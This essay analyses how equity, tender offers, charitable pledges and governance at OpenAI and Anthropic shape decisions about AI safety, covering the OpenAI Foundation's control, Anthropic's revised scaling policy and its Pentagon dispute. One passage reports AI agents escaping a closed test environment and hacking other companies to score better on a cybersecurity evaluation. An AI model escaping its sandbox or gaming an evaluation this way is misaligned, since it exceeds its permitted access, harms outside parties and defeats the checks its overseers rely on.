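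Taylor's argument justifies giving the nonprofit ordinary stock, but not necessarily as little as 26%. OpenAI could also argue that its restructuring made great success more likely by allowing it to raise more money. Assuming the caps would otherwise have stayed fixed, the restructuring would have had to make a value of $5 trillion about 2.6 times as likely to make up for the nonprofit's smaller share of that value.

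### Who appoints and removes directors

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the conditions OpenAI accepted. The Foundation has "sole" power to appoint the PBC's directors while it holds a special class of shares called Class N. It can also remove them, but the removal clause omits the word "sole".

As Not For Private Gain reads the PBC's charter, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove a director, but shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The board had nine directors in September 2026, so they could remove three in a year. They could remove, or threaten to remove, a director they thought too cautious, but the Foundation would choose any replacement.

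They would also need Microsoft's help if every share carries one vote on removal and the Foundation opposes it. The shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held 47% in October 2025 and about 55% by November 2026, both short of the two-thirds needed. Microsoft could therefore decide whether such a vote succeeded, although it cannot appoint any directors.

The PBC needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell the company, create most kinds of new stock that can vote in board elections, or weaken the Class N shares. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change of mission, or a significant reduction in its Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but has no veto. The Foundation's directors may give up the Class N shares. The memorandum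 does not specifically require notice of that, although giving up the shares might count as a change of control.

### One group of directors on two boards

The Foundation's power over the PBC's directors would matter most if the two boards had different members. At the closing, eight of the Foundation's nine directors also sat on the PBC's board, including Larry Summers, who has since left. The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. He attends PBC board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

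A director who sits on both boards must advance the mission at the Foundation, but at the PBC she must usually balance it against shareholders' financial interests. If the PBC neglected the mission, she and her colleagues would have to decide, as Foundation directors, whether to replace themselves on the PBC's board. California requires directors on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance."

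OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. As of September it had not named one, according to Not For Private Gain. It had added David Vélez and Robin Vince in July, but they joined the company's board as well as the Foundation's, and both run companies that are OpenAI customers.

A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, meaning they may not be employees or have any interest that could compromise their judgment. The board decides which directors qualify. Obsolete lists Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi among directors whose other businesses buy from OpenAI or could benefit from its growth.

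### Where shareholders' interests do not count

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not the "pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." For these issues, California and Delaware thus gave the directors a primary duty to the mission, which PBC directors normally don't have. On other issues, such as prices, advertising or political lobbying, they may weigh shareholders' returns as in any other PBC.

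The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the PBC's actions in this area. It can require safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within the risk limits OpenAI has set. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, without pushback, and had caused other delays by asking for more information.

Suppose the committee wants to hold back a model for three months, which would lose OpenAI $3 billion in sales. The rule bars its members from considering the shareholders' loss. But one of them could argue that OpenAI needs the money to stay ahead of less careful competitors, so a delay would harm the mission. OpenAI made a similar argument to California when it asked to restructure. Zvi reads the rule as also excluding competitive pressure and market timing, but doubts anyone will follow it completely.

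The Foundation also has a financial interest. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would cost the Foundation about $14 billion on paper. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant will make the Foundation favor speed when caution would serve the public better. A delay of a few months should have little effect on the share price in 2040, unless OpenAI permanently lost its place to a competitor. The temptation to favor speed would be greater near the end of the 15 years if the share price were close to the milestone.

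Outsiders can't easily judge how far the committee's power extends, because neither its contract with the PBC nor the 2024 board resolution describing its authority is public. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the Foundation had hired any staff to help them oversee the PBC. Taylor testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization," a description that leaves out its power to stop a release.

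Opinions of these terms depend on what they are compared with. Taylor writes that the nonprofit "remains in control." Zvi is angry about the money but considers the control terms about as good as could be expected, although he wishes the Foundation could dismiss the chief executive directly. Not For Private Gain calls them a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from the original structure. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The delays Kolter described are some evidence against Weissman's view, though OpenAI has not said how long they lasted or what they cost.

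### The Musk verdict and plans for a listing

Musk's lawsuit was the last serious threat to the new structure. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the conversion, and the judge had indicated that she could have blocked the restructuring if he had the right to sue. In May 2026 the jury found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The finding did not establish that the nonprofit had received a fair price or that the restructuring served its mission, nor did it limit what the attorneys general can do if OpenAI breaks its commitments.

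On June 8 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, names Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as its banks. OpenAI said a listing might be "a while" away because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. By November it planned to list in 2027. It had reportedly committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers, and Deutscher expects the November funding to help cover these costs until the listing.

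OpenAI has not confirmed that the Foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's contract will stay the same after a listing. New investors might ask for changes to either, as earlier investors did with the profit caps. The PBC could not weaken the Class N shares without the Foundation's consent, but most of the Foundation's directors would also be directors of the PBC while it was trying to sell its stock.

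## Employee wealth, share sales and giving, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion of its stock when it listed in November 2026, according to reports cited in Compton's *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, but early employees have far more than recent ones. If the total includes the seven co-founders, whose shares were worth about $140 billion at the listing price of $83, the average for everyone else is about $17 million.

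Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026) reports that the co-founders have nearly equal stakes of about 240 million shares each. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing for $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). That was only 1.4% of a typical founder's stake, and a 5% fall in the share price would still cost each of them nearly $1 billion on paper.

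*The Wall Street Journal* reported that stock pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. At that rate, an employee could build up a $4 million stake, like the engineer's in the earlier example, in less than three years, even if the share price never rose.

### The main tender offers

After Thrive Capital's purchase in early 2024, OpenAI arranged larger sales at higher prices. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell shares to SoftBank at $210 each, which valued the company at $157 billion, Fortune reported. SoftBank later bought another $1 billion of employee shares at a $300 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2025).

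The largest sale closed in October 2025. Allocations, an investment platform, puts it at about $6.6 billion, with more than 600 sellers and a limit of $30 million each. About 75 people reached the limit and received roughly a third of the money. The others averaged about $8 million each.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, early 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valuation | $500 billion | $61.5 billion | $350 billion |
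| Buyer | Outside investors | Anthropic itself | Outside investors |
| Who could sell | Current and former staff, after two years | Current and former staff, after two years | Current and former staff, after one year |
| Amount sold | $6.6 billion | Several hundred million dollars | Less than $6 billion |

Fortune describes OpenAI's two-year rule as requiring two years of employment, while Particle.news' *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation* describes it as requiring employees to have held the shares for two years. Under the second version, even a five-year employee could not sell shares she had received in the past two years.

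Anthropic's first sale was much more restrictive. Employees could sell at most 20% of their shares, up to $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. An employee with $5 million of stock could sell $1 million of it, while OpenAI's 2025 rules would have let her sell all of it if the shares were old enough.

Anthropic brought outside buyers into the 2026 sale and opened it to people with a year's service, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. Staff sold less than the $6 billion investors wanted because they were keeping shares ahead of the listing (Bloomberg's *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*). The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, more than four times the valuation in the sale. Employees who had kept their shares gained,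 but the value of each share rose by less than the company's valuation because Anthropic had issued new stock in between.

OpenAI's staff also sold less than they could have in the company's 2025 share sale, which it had enlarged to as much as $10.3 billion. A chance to sell makes employees less dependent on the share price only if they do sell, and those who expect the price to keep rising have good reason to keep their shares.

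*OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) argues that companies now use tender offers as a form of pay. Employees who expect a sale every year can treat their shares almost like a cash bonus, and they have a reason to stay on good terms with the company until the next sale.

### Vesting and Meta's offers

New employees at Anthropic wait six months for their first shares to vest, instead of the usual year, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). OpenAI cut its wait from a year to six months in 2025 and dropped it that December, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. OpenAI reportedly wanted new staff to feel able to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before their first shares vested.

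Suppose an engineer receives $6 million of stock that vests monthly over four years, or $125,000 a month. If she resigns after 11 months over a safety dispute, she keeps nearly $1.4 million of it unless the company requires a one-year wait before any stock vests. She gives up the other $4.6 million either way, so removing the wait reduces the loss only for people who leave in their first year. The loss also grows if the share price rises while she is deciding.

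Competition for staff was one reason for these changes. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta, which was building a new AI laboratory, had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed his description of the offers but hired some of OpenAI's researchers. That August, OpenAI gave many of its researchers and engineers special awards, payable over two years. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would not match individual offers, because it would be unfair to pay someone Meta had approached far more than an equally good colleague.

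The offers made it cheaper to change AI companies and, where employers responded with more unvested pay, more expensive to leave AI altogether. Suppose a researcher has $10 million of unvested stock and Meta offers her $15 million. She can move to Meta and come out ahead, much as OpenAI's staff could threaten to move to Microsoft in 2023. If she leaves the industry for a university, she loses the $10 million, or $18 million if her employer has responded with another $8 million payable over two years.

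The offer gives her more freedom to object inside the company, because she can take another well-paid job if her managers fire her for opposing a release. It protects her less if she publicly criticizes the whole industry, since Meta may not want to hire her either.

### Which terms make caution cheaper

The financial cost of leaving depends mainly on how much unvested equity an employee would forfeit. If a delay lowers the share price, however, all of the employee's equity loses value, vested or not. Vesting therefore makes it easier to quit but does not by itself make employees more willing to support a delay.

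| Change in terms | Leaving | Objecting internally | Supporting a delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter wait for the first shares | Cheaper in the first year | Cheaper in the first year | Little difference |
| More equity vested, less unvested | Cheaper | Cheaper if objectors risk dismissal | Little difference until the employee can sell |
| Regular sales instead of one listing | Cheaper if former staff can take part | Cheaper for people who have sold | Cheaper after a sale, more expensive just before one |
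| Shorter lock-up | Little difference | Cheaper once it ends | Cheaper once it ends, often more expensive before |

An employee who has $10 million of vested shares and sells 20% of her remaining shares in each of three annual tender offers would end up with about $4.9 million in cash and $5.1 million in shares, if the price stayed steady. A delay that then lowered the price by 5% would cost her $256,000. A colleague with the same shares who had to wait for a single listing would lose $500,000. Most of his savings would also depend on the few months around the listing, when bad news would be especially costly to him. But regular sales create a sensitive period every year instead of only once.

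How a lock-up affects an employee's reasons to oppose a delay depends on how long the share price stays down. Suppose a delayed model causes a 10% fall that lasts nine months. An employee who can sell in three months, and needs the money at that point, loses 10%. One who cannot sell for a year loses nothing, so she has less reason to oppose the delay. If the fall is permanent, both lose 10%. The first employee can also sell everything after three months and stop worrying about the price, while the second has to wait a year.

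In Anthropic's listing, the founders have the longest lock-up, up to a year, while other staff could sell part of their stock at once, which MOZ's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026) calls unusual. This suits their roles reasonably well. Founders have the most influence over whether to delay a model and should care least about a temporary fall in the share price, while ordinary employees gain more from being able to afford to leave.

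### How Anthropic matches donated shares

Anthropic also matches equity that its employees donate. It originally offered a three-to-one match on up to half of an employee's grant, then cut this for new staff to one to one on up to a quarter. Earlier hires kept the original terms. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) reports that about half of the staff take part and cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with $53 billion at $95 a share. That is an average match of 2.3 to one, so if every pledge carries one of the two rates, about two-thirds of the pledged stock has the three-to-one rate.

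Anthropic pays the match in nonvoting Class N shares, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Charities therefore get more money but no additional votes, and other shareholders bear the cost through dilution. Weinberg notes in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic gave to prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for charity.

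The table shows what happens to an employee with $4 million of shares who pledges as much as the match allows.

| | No pledge | Older terms | Newer terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She keeps | $4 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Charity receives | Nothing | $8 million | $2 million |
| Her loss if the price falls 5% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Charity's loss if the price falls 5% | Nothing | $400,000 | $100,000 |

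If she cares only about her own money, a delay costs her less after the pledge. But on the older terms, the total at stake rises from $200,000 to $500,000. If she values a dollar for her charity at more than 25 cents of her own, the pledge gives her more reason to worry about the share price.

The pledge becomes worth making at the same point. On the older terms, each dollar she gives up brings her charity four dollars, so she comes out ahead by her own values only if she values a charity's dollar at more than 25 cents. On the newer terms, both thresholds are 50 cents. Leaving taxes aside, anyone who pledged because she thought the gift was worth the sacrifice ends up with a stronger interest in the share price. The exceptions are people who gave out of duty, or who expect so much money to reach the same charities that another million dollars would do little good.

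OpenAI does not appear to match employees' donations. It had used the possibility of donating equity to recruit people, but it let current and former employees donate eligible shares about 18 months later than it had promised, according to a source quoted by The Verge.

### The founders' 80% pledge

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society." At the listing price, 80% of the co-founders' shares were worth about $112 billion.

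*Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and that the founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Pollard quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But Soskis expects AI donors to act more urgently than earlier ones, because they expect the technology to bring both great danger and great benefits.

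Amodei had already moved 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the listing price, into donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts that let donors recommend grants over time and have no minimum annual payout. Lichtenberg reports that he no longer owns the shares but still votes them. The founders can also give away money without losing influence, since a founder who keeps only 2% of the Class A shares held at the listing still helps decide how to vote the founders' controlling share.

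If the founders keep their promise, each will have about $4 billion left. A 5% fall in the share price would then cost each of them about $200 million instead of $1 billion, but neither loss would change how they live. For people this rich, the wish to fund something important may well be a stronger financial motive than personal spending, and the pledge leaves that motive in place.

### Does giving remove the motive?

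An employee who has pledged nothing, or has even sold all her stock, may still want Anthropic's share price to rise for the sake of charity. If her colleagues plan to give $76 billion, including the match, to causes she also supports, a 5% fall in the price would cost those causes $3.8 billion. Any pledge of her own would add very little to that loss.

But someone who cares enough about strangers to be moved by charitable losses should also care about the people an accident would hurt. In the earlier example, a delay cost shareholders $1 billion and spared the public an expected $2 billion in harm. If charities were due to receive a tenth of the company's shares, they would lose $100 million. A donor who weighed the two losses would support the delay unless she thought a dollar for her charity did more than 20 times as much good as preventing a dollar of harm. People who believe that a few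 thousand dollars can save a life in a poor country may well think so. Others may prefer to believe that the accident is less likely.

Charities are also planning for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has found investors for a supply chain that would provide recipients with many more mobile phones. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, raised its commitment to the grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, expecting much more money for this kind of work. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes philanthropies talking to prospective donors who work at AI companies. But the amounts are uncertain. Canelakes calculates that the charitable commitments of Anthropic and its employees, excluding the founders, fell from about $156 billion to $144 billion between the Thursday of the listing and the following Monday.

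Some of the recipients may work on AI itself. Coefficient Giving has long funded AI safety. Its founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally, but the nonprofit will still have more to spend if Anthropic's shares rise. If organizations that evaluate or criticize AI companies come to rely on such money, they will have a reason to be lenient toward the companies whose stock funds them. None of the evidence here shows that this has happened.

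A recipient that immediately sells donated shares no longer depends on their price. But many Anthropic employees cannot give away most of their stock until spring 2027, so until then both the donors and the charities risk a fall in its value. Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the largest funders of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their donations. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

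### What staff have done about safety

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said OpenAI had paused model training and that developers might have to pace their progress, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

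A week later, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary. On the first day it had 1,134 signers, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*). By the next day it had more than 1,200, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

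The letter shows that people who hold valuable equity can still say publicly that AI may need to slow down, but it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a loss. According to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Dario Amodei signed it and OpenAI endorsed the effort, so employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had little reason to fear their managers' reaction. The signers also asked for tools that could slow the whole industry. In the earlier example, a delay cost shareholders 5% because a competitor won customers, and much of that loss would disappear if the competitor had to wait too. A letter asking the signers' own company to stop alone would be a harder test. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not stop alone.

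An earlier letter in 2026 came somewhat closer. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating over terms that Anthropic had rejected, so the signers were opposing business their employers might want. But a military contract was worth little compared with either company's value, so refusing it would hardly have affected an employee's shares.

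The most direct complaints about money came from anonymous sources in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some people wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us," and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

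The article came out on November 24, five days after Anthropic's stock began trading, when most of its staff still could not sell the bulk of their shares. The stock fell 6.5% that day, to $81.91, which cost an employee with $10 million of shares about $650,000. Other news may have caused the fall. Still, shareholders who spoke to Mills took some risk with their own money, but little with their jobs or unvested equity, since Mills did not name them. Reporters look for people with something to say, so we cannot tell from two dozen worried sources how common the worry is among thousands of employees.

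Resignations cost people more, but there are few of them to study. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, before his first shares vested. Axios notes that others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and had presumably vested much of their stock. This fits the idea that unvested equity keeps people in their jobs, but people may also need several years to become disillusioned or confident enough to quit.

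It is harder to know why other employees said nothing. Some may be protecting their shares. Others may think their company is handling the risks well, believe they can do more good by staying and arguing in private, or may never have seen the July letter. Nobody has published a comparison of the signers' holdings with their colleagues'. Even if signers owned less stock, they would probably also be newer and younger, which could also affect their opinions.

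The end of the lock-up is a better test because it changes what people can do with their shares without changing what they know about the models. If resignations and public criticism at Anthropic rise sharply once staff can sell most of their stock in spring 2027, holding shares probably kept some of them quiet. Resignations alone would be weaker evidence, since people with $17 million often stop working for reasons unrelated to safety.

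## Decisions in which money and mission conflicted, 2025 and 2026

When a company relaxes a commitment and its shareholders gain, investors may have pushed for the change, executives may have wanted the money themselves, or competition may have forced a choice that even a charity would have made if it owned the company. These explanations overlap, since a chief executive who will need investors next year may do what they want before they ask. The explanations are easiest to separate when pressure from investors, executives' own interests and competition would lead to different decisions.

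### Gulf money for Anthropic

In July 2025 Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All* published the message, in which he acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it." But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on."

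Anthropic had never formally promised to refuse such money. But The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* notes that Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. The company had also declined Saudi money earlier, according to The American Bazaar. An Abu Dhabi company already owned Anthropic stock, but it had bought the shares from FTX's bankruptcy estate, so Anthropic received nothing from the sale.

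Amodei's main reason was that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with the leading AI companies without some of it. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the Gulf states no other privileges. He also worried that the prospect of more money in later rounds would make their requests harder to refuse. Nonvoting stock does not prevent that kind of influence. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead the $30 billion round of February 2026.

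There is no sign that existing investors demanded this, but Anthropic did need capital. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, told a court in March 2026 that the company had raised more than $60 billion and earned a little over $5 billion in revenue since it began selling products, according to The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. OpenAI was also taking Emirati money. Google did not need to, because it could pay for its AI out of advertising profits.

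Competition therefore gave a company without another source of profit a reason to want Gulf money, but didn't force it to accept any. Anthropic could have raised less and fallen somewhat behind. Amodei thought that would be worse for its mission as well as its business, and his message doesn't show which mattered more to him. Anthropic had more than 200 investors by early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), so it could probably have replaced a modest Gulf investment by then, though this would have been harder in July 2025.

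### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's 2023 statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures could not keep up.

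Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced an earlier promise with narrower ones. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Situation | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
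| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards and has a clear lead | Pause | Delay, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It lacks them, and all its close competitors have strong ones | Pause | Delay until it matches the competitors |
| It lacks them, and at least one close competitor does too | Pause | No promise to delay |

The two remaining promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The last row describes a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic would lose the most by pausing in that situation, which is also the one it said it was preparing for.

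Anthropic argues that a pause by one developer may not make anyone safer. Suppose five companies, including Anthropic, have models that could help terrorists build a weapon. If only Anthropic withdraws its model, terrorists can still use the other four, so the danger hardly changes, while Anthropic loses customers and its ability to do research on the most advanced systems. The weakness of this argument is that all five companies can make it. If they do, none of them pauses, although everyone might be safer if they all paused.

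Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, so crossing one did not persuade governments or competitors to act. Some safeguards it expected to need for later models might be impossible for one company to build, and it cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of protection against theft by foreign states "currently not possible." Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining those safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it said this would go against the policy's intent.

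These are reasonable objections to the old policy, but Anthropic's promise did not depend on what competitors did. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen," so it dropped the promise before keeping it would have required a choice between safety and market position. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now trust no laboratory's safety promises.

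Shareholders had a lot to gain from the revision. Anthropic's employee share sale in early 2026 valued the company at $350 billion, so a pause that lowered its value by 5% would have cost shareholders $17.5 billion. Yet no investor is known to have asked for the revision. Investors had just put in $30 billion while the old promise was still in force, which suggests they either found it acceptable or never expected Anthropic to keep it.

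Executives spoke about competitors instead. According to Semafor, one told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," and the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns. DeepMind has no venture investors of its own, so its leader's concerns are some evidence that competition would worry any owner, though Google also wants to sell AI. A laboratory that cared only about not causing harm itself could still have kept the promise and accepted falling behind.

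The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) could not block the revision, because the board approves changes to the RSP after consulting the trustees, and the trustees' appointees did not yet hold a majority of the board's seats. The new version did give the trustees one significant power. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a risky model mainly by arguing that competitors create the same risk anyway, both the board and the LTBT must approve its risk report. The trustees can therefore reject the argument on which the company based the revision. However, the board could remove this requirement as it removed the promise to pause, and Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

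### The dispute with the Pentagon

On the day the new policy took effect, Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to discuss two other limits, which barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused to drop them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

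American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that limited its use in autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic could not enforce these two limits technically, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do or switch the model off. In July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

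At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it didn't, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei knew of both threats when he publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

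The contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026), or closer to half a percent when spread over two years. Rao estimated that the wider ban would put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk if customers avoided Claude only in their Pentagon work, and several billion if many of them avoided Anthropic altogether. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Rao also warned that losing customers would scare off investors, and that without new investment Anthropic could not train its next models.

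Rao was trying to persuade a judge that the harm was urgent, so he had reason to emphasize the worst case. The judge suspended the measures on March 26, and the worst case didn't happen. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $19 billion a year in early March and reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Mowshowitz.

Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), which drew on seven people familiar with the talks, reports that Amodei discussed the Pentagon dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives. Some investors also approached their own contacts in the Trump administration. The investors wanted a settlement that would spare Anthropic a ban across all military contractors. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonized officials, and one person called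 it "an ego and diplomacy problem."

Investors had other business to protect. According to Rao's statement, a major investor told him that the Pentagon had contacted several of its other portfolio companies to ask about their use of Claude. Semafor's *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. But a trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to Hegseth to express concern, and one investor told Semafor that speaking out might make things worse. Investors' public silence therefore did not necessarily mean that they opposed Amodei.

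The reported pressure was also fairly mild. Investors told Anthropic that they supported it and asked for a solution, and the report does not describe any of them threatening to withhold money or demanding that Amodei drop the two limits. Most of the reported contacts came after he had refused. These contacts may have affected his tone, since he soon apologized for a leaked post attacking the Pentagon and OpenAI. He also kept negotiating. On March 4 a Pentagon official wrote to him, "we are very close here," but the two sides reached no agreement, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

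Some investors thought Amodei could not give in without alienating a core group of employees and the consumers who had come to Claude because of his stance. Claude had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. The investors' view is one of the few cases of people close to a company describing its staff as a financial reason to keep a commitment. Anthropic was arranging a share sale for employees at the time, as OpenAI had been in November 2023, but in this case investors apparently expected staff to be angrier about a retreat than about a lower share price. No survey or letter shows whether they were right about most of the staff.

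On August 27 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply chain law. The judge stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant one.

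The refusal is hard to reconcile with the argument for the new RSP. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the day of Trump's order, so the Pentagon would have advanced AI whatever Anthropic did. An OpenAI official said the company had the same two limits as Anthropic. In a leaked post, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater." If he was right, Anthropic's refusal mostly moved the work to a less careful supplier, which is what Anthropic had said a unilateral pause would do.

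Anthropic may have seen a moral difference between taking part in surveillance and failing to prevent a competitor from releasing a dangerous model. It may also have thought that a public fight would change the law or other companies' terms. But the size of the possible losses is an equally good explanation. Without the ban, refusing would have cost half a percent of revenue, and even the ban threatened only part of Anthropic's sales. With a long pause, Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading laboratories. It had accepted a loss similar in size to the Pentagon contract before, when it cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party and, by its own account, gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue (Anthropic).

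### Delayed releases at OpenAI

OpenAI's closest equivalent is the two delays that its nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee formally requested without meeting resistance, according to the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. Normally, Stokel-Walker explains, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee has to step in if it disagrees. At Anthropic, version 3.0 of the RSP also leaves the decision to an executive, but the conditions for outside approval are different.

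| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who normally decides | The chief executive or a person he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff |
| Who can stop a release | The nonprofit's safety committee, in any case that concerns safety | The board or the LTBT, if the company relies heavily on the risk from competitors |
| Who else hears of the decision | Not specified in public | The board and the LTBT receive the risk report after approval |

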